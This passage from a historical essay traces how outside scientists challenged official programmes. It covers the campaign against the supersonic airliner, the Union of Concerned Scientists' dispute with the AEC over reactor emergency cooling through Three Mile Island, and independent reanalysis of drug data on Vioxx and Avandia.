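William Shurcliff, a physicist at an accelerator run by Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became interested in sonic booms after reading an article by Bo Lundberg, a Swedish aviation expert. In March 1967 he and the Harvard biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Shurcliff ran it from home in the evenings and at weekends, and addressed its newsletters on a machine he had built himself. After six months the league had 1,250 members in 39 states, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Protest Blossoms as Sonic Booms*, and it later had about 4,000.

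Shurcliff's most effective work was probably his maps of "bang zones", which showed people whether they lived under a likely route. He sent press releases to some 200 newspapers, and in 1967 and 1968 an average of five papers a day used them. His handbook on the aircraft sold more than 100,000 copies. He relied entirely on public sources, but the main problem could be understood without inside information, because speed was the aircraft's only advantage and the speed caused the boom.

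In 1969 the government promised that the aircraft would not fly at supersonic speed over the United States, and in 1972 the FAA banned all commercial jets from doing so. Primack and von Hippel give Shurcliff more credit for the ban than anyone else. The promise also hurt the airliner's business case, because the FAA had based many of its sales estimates on flights over land.

### The reports on the airliner

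When Nixon took office he ordered two reviews of the supersonic airliner programme. Panels of officials from several departments reported that Concorde's prospects were doubtful, that the American aircraft might not be able to compete with ordinary jets, and that a very high percentage of people would find its boom intolerable. Garwin led the other review, by outside experts, which recommended that the government end the contracts and stop paying for the prototype. In September 1969 Nixon decided to go ahead anyway and kept both reviews confidential.

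Henry Reuss, a congressman from Wisconsin, managed to get the officials' review published that autumn. Publication made almost no difference to the next vote, which the programme won easily. The administration refused to release Garwin's report. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wrote to Reuss that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report was "highly critical". DuBridge had privately advised against the airliner. He later told a congressman that he was a soldier and would support the president's decision.

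But DuBridge had mentioned the Garwin report in public, so congressional committees invited Garwin to testify. He could not disclose the report, but he could give his own views based on public information. He said that the SST would make as much noise at take-off as fifty jumbo jets together, and the government's own technical witnesses eventually accepted this.

Two environmentalists sued for the report under the Freedom of Information Act, the 1966 law that gives anyone a right to government records, with certain exceptions. In April 1971 the D.C. Circuit, which had ruled for the Environmental Defense Fund the year before, overturned a lower court's decision for the government. Bazelon (1971), in *Soucie v. David*, held that the report belonged to an agency and not just to the president, and that the government might keep advice secret but generally not facts. The government released the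 report that August, and in a letter printed by the Environmental Law Reporter (1971) it attributed the release to "certain impressions" that it was hiding data. Congress had ended the programme five months earlier.

Officials expected advisers to stay loyal even after losing an argument, and a former presidential science adviser told The Harvard Crimson that people considered it bad taste for advisers to join a public debate. Nixon later dismantled the system of presidential science advice. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) attributes this to his advisers' public opposition on missile defence and the airliner. The critics had won partly because a president chose to hear independent scientists, and later presidents heard fewer of them.

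### How Congress ended the airliner

Senators from Washington State, the home of Boeing, sat on the committees that handed out money, so they could reward or punish their colleagues. One of them, Warren Magnuson, boasted after the 1967 vote that he could have won half of the opponents' nineteen votes if he had needed them. Many senators could also vote against the programme to please their constituents because they were sure it would pass.

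That changed in 1970, an election year in which the environment had become a major issue. Laurence Moss, a young engineer who had worked at the Department of Transportation, united the groups opposed to the airliner in the Coalition Against the SST. When the department sent members of Congress a map of the money each state would receive in contracts, the economist George Eads drew one showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they got back. Fifteen well-known economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, published statements against the programme. Russell Train, the president's chief environmental adviser, testified about airport noise and raised a possible threat to the ozone layer.

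In May 1970 the House of Representatives approved funding for the supersonic airliner by 176 votes to 172. The Senate rejected it in December by 52 to 41, and in March 1971 both houses voted against further funding. By then the government had spent nearly $1 billion, and no American supersonic airliner had flown.

### What else weakened the two programmes

The airliner had serious problems that Shurcliff did not create. As early as 1963, a study the government used for its sales estimates found "no economic justification" for the aircraft. By 1970 the economy was weak and the budget tight, and *The Supersonic Transport*, Primack and von Hippel's chapter on the case, concludes that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money. Horwitch, who studied the programme's politics, also cites technical failures, bureaucratic conflict and doubts about its managers.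 The sonic boom drew attention to a project that might otherwise have continued out of habit and favours, and the economics gave members of Congress a respectable reason to vote against it.

Missile defence was harder to stop because its supporters could say the country's survival depended on it. The Vietnam War weakened that argument by making Congress less willing to trust the Pentagon and by using up money. But the war was already unpopular in June 1968, when only 34 senators voted to delay Sentinel. Fourteen months later, 50 voted to stop Safeguard. The suburban protests and the arrival of a new president came between those votes. Some Democrats probably found it easier to oppose Nixon's system than Johnson's.

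The 1972 treaty settled the matter by limiting the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites each. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, told Congress he had accepted the treaty because he had concluded that Congress would never pay for the full system. However, the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty* records that his deputy called the American system a "catalyst" for the agreement, and the administration had used the same argument to win votes for Safeguard. Both explanations may be right, since a half-built system that Congress was reluctant to finish was worth trading away. Private talks between Soviet and American scientists may also have helped.

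In both cases respected scientists could challenge officials' claims, ordinary people could see a danger to themselves, and Congress had to keep voting on the programs. But the Army could move its missiles to places with few voters, and the protests then lost much of their force. The airliner's promoters gave up supersonic flights over land, but they still needed airports near big cities, where the engine noise would reach millions of people.

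Concorde suggests how much the budget votes mattered. It made the same kind of sonic boom, and Shurcliff's league provided about a third of the money for the British campaign against it. But Britain and France had agreed by treaty to build it together, which made it hard for either to withdraw, and it entered service in 1976.

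## The Union of Concerned Scientists and reactor safety, 1971 to 1979

Congress could stop the supersonic airliner by refusing to pay for it, but power companies paid for their own reactors, so opponents of nuclear power had no yearly funding vote to win. They could, however, challenge each reactor twice, because a company needed one federal licence to build it and another to run it. In 1971 the Union of Concerned Scientists used the hearing on the Pilgrim reactor in Plymouth to ask whether the emergency cooling in new reactors would work. The Atomic Energy Commission did not know, and had tried to keep its doubts private.

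### Why a reactor can melt after it shuts down

A large reactor of that time held about a hundred tons of uranium in tens of thousands of fuel rods, which were thin metal tubes about twelve feet long, filled with uranium fuel. Splitting uranium atoms heated the fuel, and water flowing between the rods carried the heat away. In normal operation the water kept the tubes, called cladding, at about 600°F, although the centre of the fuel reached about 4,000°F.

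If a large pipe broke, most of the water would turn to steam and rush out. The chain reaction would stop, because it needs water to slow down the neutrons that keep it going. But the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and keep producing heat. Just after shutdown, this "decay heat" is about 7% of the reactor's full-power heat output. A plant that generates a billion watts of electricity produces about three billion watts of heat, so some 200 million watts would still be heating a core with no water around it.

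The emergency core cooling system has to flood the core again within about a minute. As the rods get hotter, the cladding swells and may burst, which narrows the channels the water must flow through. The hot zirconium in the cladding also reacts with steam. This reaction gives off more heat, releases explosive hydrogen, and makes the metal brittle, so the rods may shatter when cold water finally reaches them. If the core lost its shape, water might not get through it at all. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, Primack and von Hippel's chapter on the dispute, an uncooled core would start to melt within minutes and burn through the reactor's six-inch steel vessel within about an hour.

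The AEC had originally relied on the containment, the thick concrete building around the reactor, to hold whatever escaped. In the mid-1960s reactors grew so large that its advisers no longer trusted the containment to survive a melted core. Emergency cooling then became the main protection against disaster, but engineers had designed it largely from computer calculations and tested it very little. A test reactor in Idaho was years behind schedule. The AEC had moved money from safety research to its favourite project, the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses.

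### The Idaho tests and the interim rule

In November and December 1970, a contractor in Idaho ran four small tests of emergency reactor cooling. The model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and used electric heat instead of uranium. The researchers let the cooling water escape through a break and then pumped in emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break.

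The model was smaller than a real reactor and had only one loop of pipe to carry water. A real plant had two to four, so water would have had other ways to reach the core. The tests therefore did not show that emergency cooling would fail there. But nobody had predicted the result, so the computer programs used to design the cooling systems might be wrong.

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which a contractor ran for the AEC, also found that cladding might swell by more than 100%. Industry experiments had suggested that it would swell by no more than 60%. Reactor makers claimed that cladding would withstand temperatures up to 2,700°F, but at Oak Ridge it became seriously brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or thirty-five minutes at 1,950°F.

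*Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes how the AEC handled these results. Walker was the historian of the AEC's successor, the NRC, which let him see all its records and draw his own conclusions. The AEC's director of regulation set up a task force under Stephen Hanauer, a nuclear engineer, and hoped to avoid public discussion until the group reported. Hanauer soon learned that the Idaho contractor had taken the test model apart and had no money to rebuild it, and that eight of the project's twelve researchers were about to lose their jobs. The AEC told its congressional oversight committee only after two members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on 26 May 1971.

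On 19 June, before Hanauer's group had finished, the AEC announced an interim rule that took effect without a hearing. A reactor's owner had to show by calculation that, after the worst pipe break, the cladding would stay below 2,300°F and no more than 1% of it would react with water or steam. The core also had to keep a shape that water could cool. To account for the Idaho tests, the AEC required owners to assume that the emergency water pumped in during the first phase of the accident would miss the core. A few plants would have to reduce their power slightly, by an estimated 7 or 8% at two reactors in Florida.

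Walker concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons. It was reviewing more than fifty reactor applications, some regions were short of electricity, and Congress was about to hold hearings on slow licensing. President Nixon had also just endorsed the breeder reactor, and doubts about reactor safety could have lost the project votes. Walker thinks that the technical problem was serious but solvable, and that the AEC turned it into a public relations disaster by trying to reassure people before it had the answers.

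### From Plymouth to a national hearing

The Union and the Sierra Club had already filed their petition on the Pilgrim reactor when the Union heard about the Idaho tests from a Chicago group opposing reactors around Lake Michigan. Ford, Kendall, another physicist named James MacKenzie, and a nuclear engineer named Ian Forbes then taught themselves how emergency cooling was supposed to work. Kendall later admitted that when they wrote their first report, he was unsure of even the basic differences between the two main types of reactor.

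Walker points out that the July 1971 report added no new information about cooling, but it was the first account that ordinary people could follow. The group took a 1957 AEC study of a large release of radioactivity and scaled it up to the new, bigger reactors. On a calm night, they wrote, the cloud could kill people up to 75 miles downwind, in a strip up to two miles wide. They called for a halt to new operating licences. For an accident to kill people that far away, a pipe would have to break, the emergency cooling fail, the containment leak and the weather be unfavourable, and nobody then had a good estimate of how likely this was.

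Three months later the group attacked the interim rule itself, which was harder because it meant disputing the AEC's technical judgement. They looked for weak points instead of trying to match the agency's knowledge of reactors. The rule's calculations assumed that the core would keep its shape, but Oak Ridge had published tests in which fuel rods swelled, buckled and burst hundreds of degrees below the 2,300°F limit. The AEC had cancelled funding for those experiments in June 1971.

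In November the three remaining members of the team (Forbes had gone back to teaching) went to Oak Ridge and were surprised that the scientists there largely shared their doubts. Kendall had used the laboratory's data to calculate that about 85% of the fuel rods could swell enough to block 70 to 100% of the nearby water channel, and he asked whether he was using the numbers properly. Donald Trauger, an associate director of the laboratory, reported to AEC headquarters that Kendall was, within the limits of the data's accuracy. The visitors went home with useful documents and, more importantly, the trust of people who wrote the AEC's reports.

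The Pilgrim petition itself had little success. The licensing board agreed to hear only one of the group's thirty-one objections on safety and radiation, according to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1974). The board rejected seventeen as irrelevant, too general or plainly without merit, and treated ten as attacks on the AEC's rules, which a local board had no power to change. The group dropped the other three.

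Ford had more success at Indian Point, on the Hudson River north of New York City, where he questioned witnesses on behalf of the opponents of a second reactor. In December 1971 the board there told the AEC that it had serious questions about the interim rule and did not have enough information to grant a licence. Any other board could now have reached the same conclusion. The AEC had foreseen this risk and had announced the national rulemaking on emergency cooling in late November. Primack and von Hippel describe the national hearing as a response to the Indian Point board, but the dates suggest that the AEC was trying to act before the board did.

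### What the AEC's own experts said

The hearing opened in January 1972. The participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, a group of eighteen utilities, and the coalition of citizens' groups, for which the Union did the technical work. Ford and Kendall note that the board members who took the evidence were AEC employees. The AEC had first wanted the hearing to be only advisory, but after negotiations it agreed to base its decision on the evidence presented. It refused to let the citizens' groups subpoena documents or witnesses, though intervenors in local hearings could do so.

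The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that the law required the AEC to consult, declined to send anyone to the hearing. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), it told the agency's chairman that the public should get the committee's advice only in written consensus reports. That kept any disagreement among its members out of public view, although the committee did answer written questions from the citizens' groups in October.

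The groups' lawyer, Myron Cherry, threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, and the AEC released many internal memos. One, dated 1 June 1971, came from Morris Rosen, who ran a branch of the AEC's reactor standards division, and his deputy, Robert Colmar. They told the agency's task force that the computer programs did not predict the performance of emergency cooling well enough to be a basis for licensing. The AEC announced its interim rule less than three weeks later. At the hearing Colmar called the rule "a triumph of hope over reason" and said that reactors should run at reduced power until there was more experimental evidence.

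Cherry also asked whether anyone on Hanauer's task force could not support the official testimony. Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. He explained that a cooling system that passed the rule might not prevent a meltdown if one quantity in the calculations was 20% lower than the AEC assumed. Other witnesses thought an error of that size was possible. Hanauer disagreed with Lauben but admitted, when Cherry asked, that Lauben understood the subject better than he did.

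Philip Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge metallurgist whose fuel-rod experiments the AEC had stopped, submitted bland written testimony. Under questioning he said that many of his colleagues shared his concerns about the rule, and when asked to support this, he read out twenty-eight names. One was William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge. In December 1971 Cottrell had written to AEC headquarters that he and his colleagues were not certain the rule would provide reasonable assurance of effective cooling. One of his superiors then asked headquarters to return the letter, claiming it was only a draft, which Cottrell denied in his testimony.

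The most damaging admission concerned the AEC's own research reports. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the contractor in Idaho, testified in April 1972 that the laboratory had to send its reports to AEC headquarters for review before publishing them. In the reports on the failed cooling tests, it had been forced to remove nearly all discussion of what the results meant for real reactors. The next day Cherry asked Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development and safety research for the AEC, whether his office was censoring the reports. Shaw replied that, in the sense he thought Cherry meant, it was. He said reports should contain facts, not speculation. Haire, recalled to the stand, said the office wanted to avoid having to answer questions from the public.

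Ford then questioned Shaw on the testimony that Shaw insisted he had written himself. Shaw could not say which documents he had used, or whether a formula central to the rule described steady conditions or rapidly changing ones. A nuclear trade newsletter reported that Ford had "verbally floored" him.

These witnesses were more convincing than the Union could have been alone, because they worked for the AEC or its contractors and had reasons to keep quiet. But they did not ask for everything the Union wanted. Cottrell, Lauben and Rittenhouse thought the rule was not cautious enough, and the people on Rittenhouse's list did not testify about how strong their reservations were. The AEC later argued that none of the experts its opponents relied on would have supported shutting down or slowing twenty plants.

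### Why insiders needed outsiders

Kendall defended the Union's evidence through almost two weeks of cross-examination in August 1972. Near the end, a lawyer for Westinghouse, the biggest reactor maker, sarcastically asked Kendall whether anyone knew more about emergency cooling than he and Ford did. Kendall replied that the people at Oak Ridge knew far more. He said their trouble was "that they are not heard", and that the Union could help because it was free to speak.

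The treatment of the dissenters supports him. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory job just before the hearing began, and Colmar asked for a transfer. Haire lost his position after testifying, though his employer denied punishing him. The company's president had earlier warned employees that he could not guarantee the job of anyone whose remarks damaged relations with the AEC. Someone on the AEC's legal staff mistakenly gave Ford a list of advice for witnesses that included "Never disagree with established policy." But the AEC's chairman, James Schlesinger, personally told the director of Oak Ridge that his staff should testify without holding back.

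The outsiders had the right to cross-examine and a lawyer who knew what to ask for, but they could not have used either without AEC insiders who were willing to talk. Kendall and Ford won them over by learning the subject first. However, the citizens' groups naturally looked for insiders who agreed with them, so the public heard less about the experiments in which emergency cooling had worked as predicted, or about the AEC's cautious assumption that the largest pipe would break completely.

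### Seventeen licences and a slightly stricter rule

In autumn 1972, while the hearing was still going on, the AEC told its local boards to ignore the cooling issue and go ahead with licensing seventeen new plants, arguing that the plants were needed and safe enough. The citizens' groups felt betrayed. Kendall concluded that the AEC had used the national hearing mainly to get an awkward question out of the local hearings while many plants came into service.

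Kendall was probably right about the effect. But the AEC had announced in January that local licensing would continue under the interim rule, so the groups could have known that taking part would not freeze licences. Pilgrim received its licence on 15 September 1972.

The Union went to court over Pilgrim and lost. The judges said that if the AEC had to settle every challenge to its rules before issuing licences, opponents could impose a moratorium whenever they liked. They did not think it unreasonable to issue licences while experts disagreed, since scientists are rarely unanimous. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Injunction Sought Against Operation of 20 Nuclear Power Plants* (1973) describes a suit that Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth brought that year to stop twenty plants licensed under the interim rule. A trial judge dismissed the case, and the AEC refused a petition to shut the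 plants or reduce their power. In *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal, partly because the petitioners had never taken part in the hearing.

On 28 December 1973 the AEC issued its final rule. Three of the four reactor manufacturers had asked it to weaken the interim version, and the fourth, General Electric, opposed making it any stricter. The Union had argued that the AEC did not know enough to license water-cooled reactors at all. The AEC largely adopted its staff's proposals, which were a little stricter than the interim rule.

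| Calculated result of the worst pipe break | Interim rule, June 1971 | Final rule, December 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest point on the cladding | 2,300°F | 2,200°F |
| Reaction of cladding with water or steam, whole core | 1% of the cladding | Hydrogen equal to 1% of the cladding reacting |
| Oxidation at the worst point | No numerical limit | 17% of the cladding's thickness |
| Shape of the core | Still coolable | Still coolable |
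| Cooling after the accident | For as long as needed | For as long as needed |

The 17% limit was needed because a maximum temperature could not be enough by itself. The Oak Ridge tests had shown that cladding could become brittle at a moderate temperature if it stayed hot for long enough, since oxidation depends on both temperature and time. *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis* describes the two limits as stand-ins for the AEC's real goal, a core that water could still cool. Engineers kept using the evidence from the hearing long afterwards. Hache and Chung (2001), in *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria*, went back to the hearing records to work out how far the limits applied to newer alloys.

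Kendall called the changes largely cosmetic. He understated the effect of the new limits, but he was right that they did not supply the missing experiments. The AEC's staff had thought some plants might have to cut power by up to 20% until their owners improved the cooling systems. Meanwhile, the manufacturers were redesigning their cores to spread the heat over more fuel, which would lower temperatures in an accident.

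### The reorganisation and the end of the AEC

The hearing had a larger effect on who ran safety research. In May 1972 Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee, Oak Ridge's home state, tried to take the work away from Shaw, but Schlesinger and the senior members of the congressional committee defended him. The Union kept up its campaign in the press and persuaded Nader to join in January 1973. That month Nixon moved Schlesinger to the Central Intelligence Agency, and Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist, took over the AEC. In May she moved research on the safety of ordinary reactors out of Shaw's division, and a few weeks later demanded his resignation. The trade press reported that researchers in Idaho were "dancing in the streets".

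This probably would not have happened without Shaw's poor performance on the witness stand, or without the evidence that his office had edited reports and neglected research. But it also took a new chairman with no attachment to Shaw, and Baker's proposal was already available for her to adopt.

Ford had testified that an agency told to promote nuclear power could not judge its safety objectively. In 1974 Congress split the AEC, giving research and development to one agency and regulation to the new NRC, which opened in January 1975. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) lists several causes of the split. People had suggested separate agencies since the 1950s. By the early 1970s the AEC had also lost public trust through disputes over hot water discharged by power plants, radiation limits and environmental reviews (the Calvert Cliffs case), and had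 picked an unsuitable salt mine in Kansas for nuclear waste.

The immediate push came from the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74. Nixon asked Congress for a separate agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably do it faster. The critics got the reform they wanted partly because its other supporters hoped for more reactors. The emergency cooling dispute had helped discredit the AEC, but it probably would not have ended the agency in 1974 without the energy crisis.

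### The reactor risk study

The AEC had never been able to say how likely a serious accident was. In 1972 it commissioned a study from Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who worked with AEC staff. They used fault trees, diagrams that start from a failure, such as no water reaching the core, and trace back the combinations of broken parts and mistakes that could cause it. If two pumps each fail once in a hundred attempts, and their failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts. The team combined many such figures and put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. A summary compared the risk with those of fires, air crashes, earthquakes and other dangers, and made nuclear power look very safe.

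The AEC released a draft in August 1974. That November the Union and the Sierra Club submitted a critique by Kendall and Sidney Moglewer, an analyst at the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas, which put the risk of an accident in the early 1980s at more than 400 times the study's figure. Gruss's *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* gives the group's main reasons. MacKenzie said that the aerospace industry had tried similar methods and found them unreliable. The critics also complained that officials left out the study's limits and uncertainties whenever they summarised it for the public. A physicist who had worked on the critique added that people who earned their living from nuclear power had written the study.

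A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama soon revealed a weakness in the method. In March 1975 a worker there was using a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation on electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. Backup systems shared the same cable trays, so their failures were not independent. If one event can knock out both pumps, the chance of losing them together may be nearer one in a hundred than one in 10,000.

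The final version of the study appeared in October 1975, and the Union published a book-length critique in 1977. That year, after Representative Morris Udall objected to the study's summary, the NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Its members included Frank von Hippel, who had written with Primack about the cooling dispute, and Herbert Kouts, whom Ray had put in charge of safety research after Shaw. The group reported in September 1978 that fault trees were a valuable method and that the study was an advance on earlier work. But it also found that the study greatly understated how uncertain its numbers were and that the summary described the study badly. The group could not tell whether the numbers were too high or too low.

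The Union was therefore right about the uncertainty and the summary, but it had no such support for its factor of 400, and estimating that factor required the same kind of knowledge that the study lacked. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall estimate of risk reliable, but it kept using the method. The outside critics had been making these objections for more than four years, but the NRC acted only after a group it had chosen agreed with them.

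The review group also noticed that research and rules at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, even though the study had found that small leaks, equipment upsets and human mistakes contributed a large part of the danger. Both sides had mostly overlooked this. The NRC acknowledged in an account of its research that the large pipe break got most of the attention largely because of the emergency cooling hearings, although it was only one of some 47 starting events that safety reports analysed.

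### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open on the second reactor at the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and water began to escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the control room instruments did not make the leak clear, and the operators cut the flow to a trickle without realising that the reactor was losing water. By the time experts understood what had happened and flooded the core, about half of it had melted.

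For several days nobody outside the plant could get a clear account of the danger. The governor advised pregnant women and families with small children to leave. NRC officials then worried that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode, until they worked out that the vessel held too little oxygen for that. About 144,000 people left the area over five days.

The containment held, and according to Walker and Wellock, less than 20 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer in the area that researchers could attribute to the accident.

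The accident at Three Mile Island did not settle the old argument about emergency cooling. The Union had feared that the water would not reach the core, but in this accident it could have reached the core if operators had not reduced the flow. Later tests suggested that the systems would work better than the critics had feared. The accident was less severe than the catastrophe described in the 1971 report, but it did not fully test the containment, because the operators got water back into the vessel before the core could melt through it.

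The accident was worse for the regulators, who had treated one this severe as almost impossible. American power reactors had run for a few hundred reactor-years by 1979, so at Rasmussen's estimated rate of one melted core in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing even one was roughly one in fifty. One accident is weak evidence about a rate, but this one made the estimate look optimistic. The NRC also discovered that similar malfunctions had happened at other plants and that nobody had collected the reports and passed on the warning.

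The critics bear some responsibility for the narrow focus on large pipes. They challenged the AEC on the accident described in its own rules because they had documents, witnesses and a right to be heard on that subject. A hearing on how operators responded to confusing instrument readings might have done more to prevent Three Mile Island, but no rule or failed experiment gave anyone an obvious reason to ask for one.

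After the accident the NRC made operator training and licensing tests harder, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, and began to study small leaks and collect reports from working reactors. It issued no new operating licences until February 1980. It also required evacuation plans for people within ten miles of a plant, which gave state governments a kind of leverage that the Union never had. New York refused to help plan for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which never went into commercial service.

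For the first time, a survey found that more people opposed building new plants than favoured it, though most did not want to close the existing ones. Power companies had stopped ordering reactors the year before, and cancelled many earlier orders. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and construction had become very expensive. Safety changes and hearings added to the cost, but the Union never persuaded the AEC, the NRC or a court to impose the moratorium it had asked for in 1971.

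## Outside reanalysis of drug data: Vioxx, Avandia and Tamiflu

Doctors who doubted a medicine often could not see the trial results at all, whereas the Union of Concerned Scientists could at least read the AEC's research reports, even if officials had edited them. A drug company must test a medicine on people before selling it, and it usually designs the trials, pays for them and keeps the records. Regulators see much of this material, but for a long time they showed outsiders little of it. In the disputes over the painkiller Vioxx, the diabetes drug Avandia and the influenza drug Tamiflu, critics first had to get the data, most of which came through lawsuits, a legal settlement and public pressure.

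### What a drug company holds

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients at random to either the new drug or a comparison, which is an older drug or a placebo (a dummy pill). The groups should then be alike in age, smoking habits and everything else, so if one group has many more heart attacks, the treatment is the likely cause. The epidemiologists who studied smoking could not run such trials because they could not make people smoke.

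A drug trial's results exist in several forms (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*). A journal article, if the company publishes one, gives totals and averages in a few pages. An online trial register gives a summary. The clinical study report, which the company writes for regulators, describes the trial's design and results in detail and can run to thousands of pages. All of these come from the patient-level data, the records of what each participant took, what happened to them and when.

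Patient-level data are most useful when the harm is rare. An article may group all heart problems together, or leave them out because the trial was about something else. With individual records, a researcher can count heart attacks the same way across many trials and see how long each person had been taking the drug.

### Vioxx

The American company Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, one involved in pain and inflammation and one that protects the stomach. Vioxx blocked mainly the first. To see whether this spared the stomach, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR, which gave Vioxx or naproxen to 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a history of the family of drugs that includes Vioxx, it worked as well as naproxen and caused about half as many serious stomach and bowel problems,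 but patients on Vioxx had about five times as many heart attacks.

The trial's researchers suggested that naproxen might protect the heart, as aspirin does, by making blood less likely to clot. They could not test this because nobody in the trial had taken a placebo. The results would look the same whether Vioxx caused heart attacks, naproxen prevented them, or both. However, to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of every five heart attacks, while aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. Naproxen could therefore be the whole explanation only if chance had exaggerated the difference, which was possible because the trial had only about two dozen heart attacks.

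In August 2001 Debabrata Mukherjee, Steven Nissen and Eric Topol, cardiologists at the non-profit Cleveland Clinic, published their own analysis. They drew partly on documents that the FDA had released for a public meeting of its advisers that February. They calculated that patients on Vioxx were 2.38 times as likely as those on naproxen to have a heart attack, stroke or similar event. Because the trial had no placebo group, they compared the heart attack rate on Vioxx, 0.74% a year, with the 0.52% rate among people who had taken a placebo in older trials of aspirin. This was a weak comparison, because the Vioxx patients had rheumatoid arthritis, and people with that condition have more heart disease than the mostly healthy volunteers in the aspirin trials. The cardiologists asked for a trial designed to settle the question.

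They could not make Merck run one, and the FDA did not order one. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, an article on how regulators monitor drugs already on sale, says the agency required Merck only to add precautions to the label, although other scientists were also calling for more tests.

Merck inadvertently answered the question with another trial, APPROVe, which compared Vioxx with a placebo to find out whether the drug stopped growths in the bowel from coming back. Among 2,586 patients, 46 on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, against 26 on the placebo, according to *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*. Naproxen could not explain this difference. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, more than three years after the Cleveland analysis.

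David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, had meanwhile studied the records of about 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health plan, and also concluded that Vioxx was dangerous, especially at high doses. In November 2004 he told a Senate committee that his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions and that the FDA could not protect the country from another Vioxx. As a whistleblower from inside the FDA, Graham could describe how the agency had handled the warnings, which the Cleveland doctors could not.

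Nobody knows how many people Vioxx harmed. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on companies that write research papers for academics to sign, cites an estimate by Graham and his colleagues of up to 120,000 heart attacks and similar events in the United States, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* suggests there might have been 1.3 million such events worldwide. That figure comes from multiplying the excess in APPROVe, 16 events per 1,000 patients, by the 80 million people who used Vioxx. It is almost certainly too high, because many people took the drug for only a few weeks, while APPROVe patients took it for up to three years.

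Merck's internal papers came out after patients and their families sued. They showed that Merck staff had written the first draft of an article on a trial called ADVANTAGE, then sent it to Jeffrey Lisse, the listed first author, for editing. The published article left out the deaths of some participants. Lisse later said he had relied on the heart data "presented to me". Like the tobacco papers, the documents helped establish what the company had done, but by then Merck had stopped selling Vioxx.

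### The Paxil settlement

The data on Avandia became public because of a dispute over an antidepressant. On 2 June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), the British company that made both Avandia and the antidepressant Paxil. He accused the company of hiding trials in which Paxil worked no better than a placebo in children and teenagers, and in some cases seemed more likely to cause suicidal thoughts. The lawsuit quoted a 1998 internal memo about managing the release of the data to "minimize any potential negative commercial impact".

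GSK announced two weeks later that it would create a public register of its trials. In August it settled for $2.5 million without admitting that it had broken the law. The settlement, the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, legally required the register to cover all of GSK's drugs. The company had to post a summary of every study it had sponsored and completed since 27 December 2000, as well as older ones that could matter to a doctor's decisions about drugs it was still promoting. But it could decide "in its sole discretion" whether to show researchers the full reports and the underlying data.

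GSK started with Avandia, planning to post the results of 65 trials on 1 September 2004. Thirty employees had spent a month assembling them (KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*). Neither Spitzer nor GSK seems to have expected what outsiders would do with the results. The FDA had not asked any company to post trial results. Five months after the settlement, Spitzer said in a speech that the agency had been "nowhere" on the issue (Pink Sheet's *N.Y. AG Spitzer Criticizes FDA "Silence" On Disclosing Rx Trial Data*).

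### Pooling the Avandia trials

The FDA approved Avandia in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. Nobody had shown that it prevented heart disease, which causes most deaths among people with diabetes. In the trials before approval, patients on Avandia had higher levels of harmful cholesterol and somewhat more heart trouble, though the difference could have been due to chance. European regulators therefore insisted that GSK run a long trial, called RECORD, to track heart problems in patients taking the drug. Annual sales had reached $3.3 billion by 2006, before RECORD was finished.

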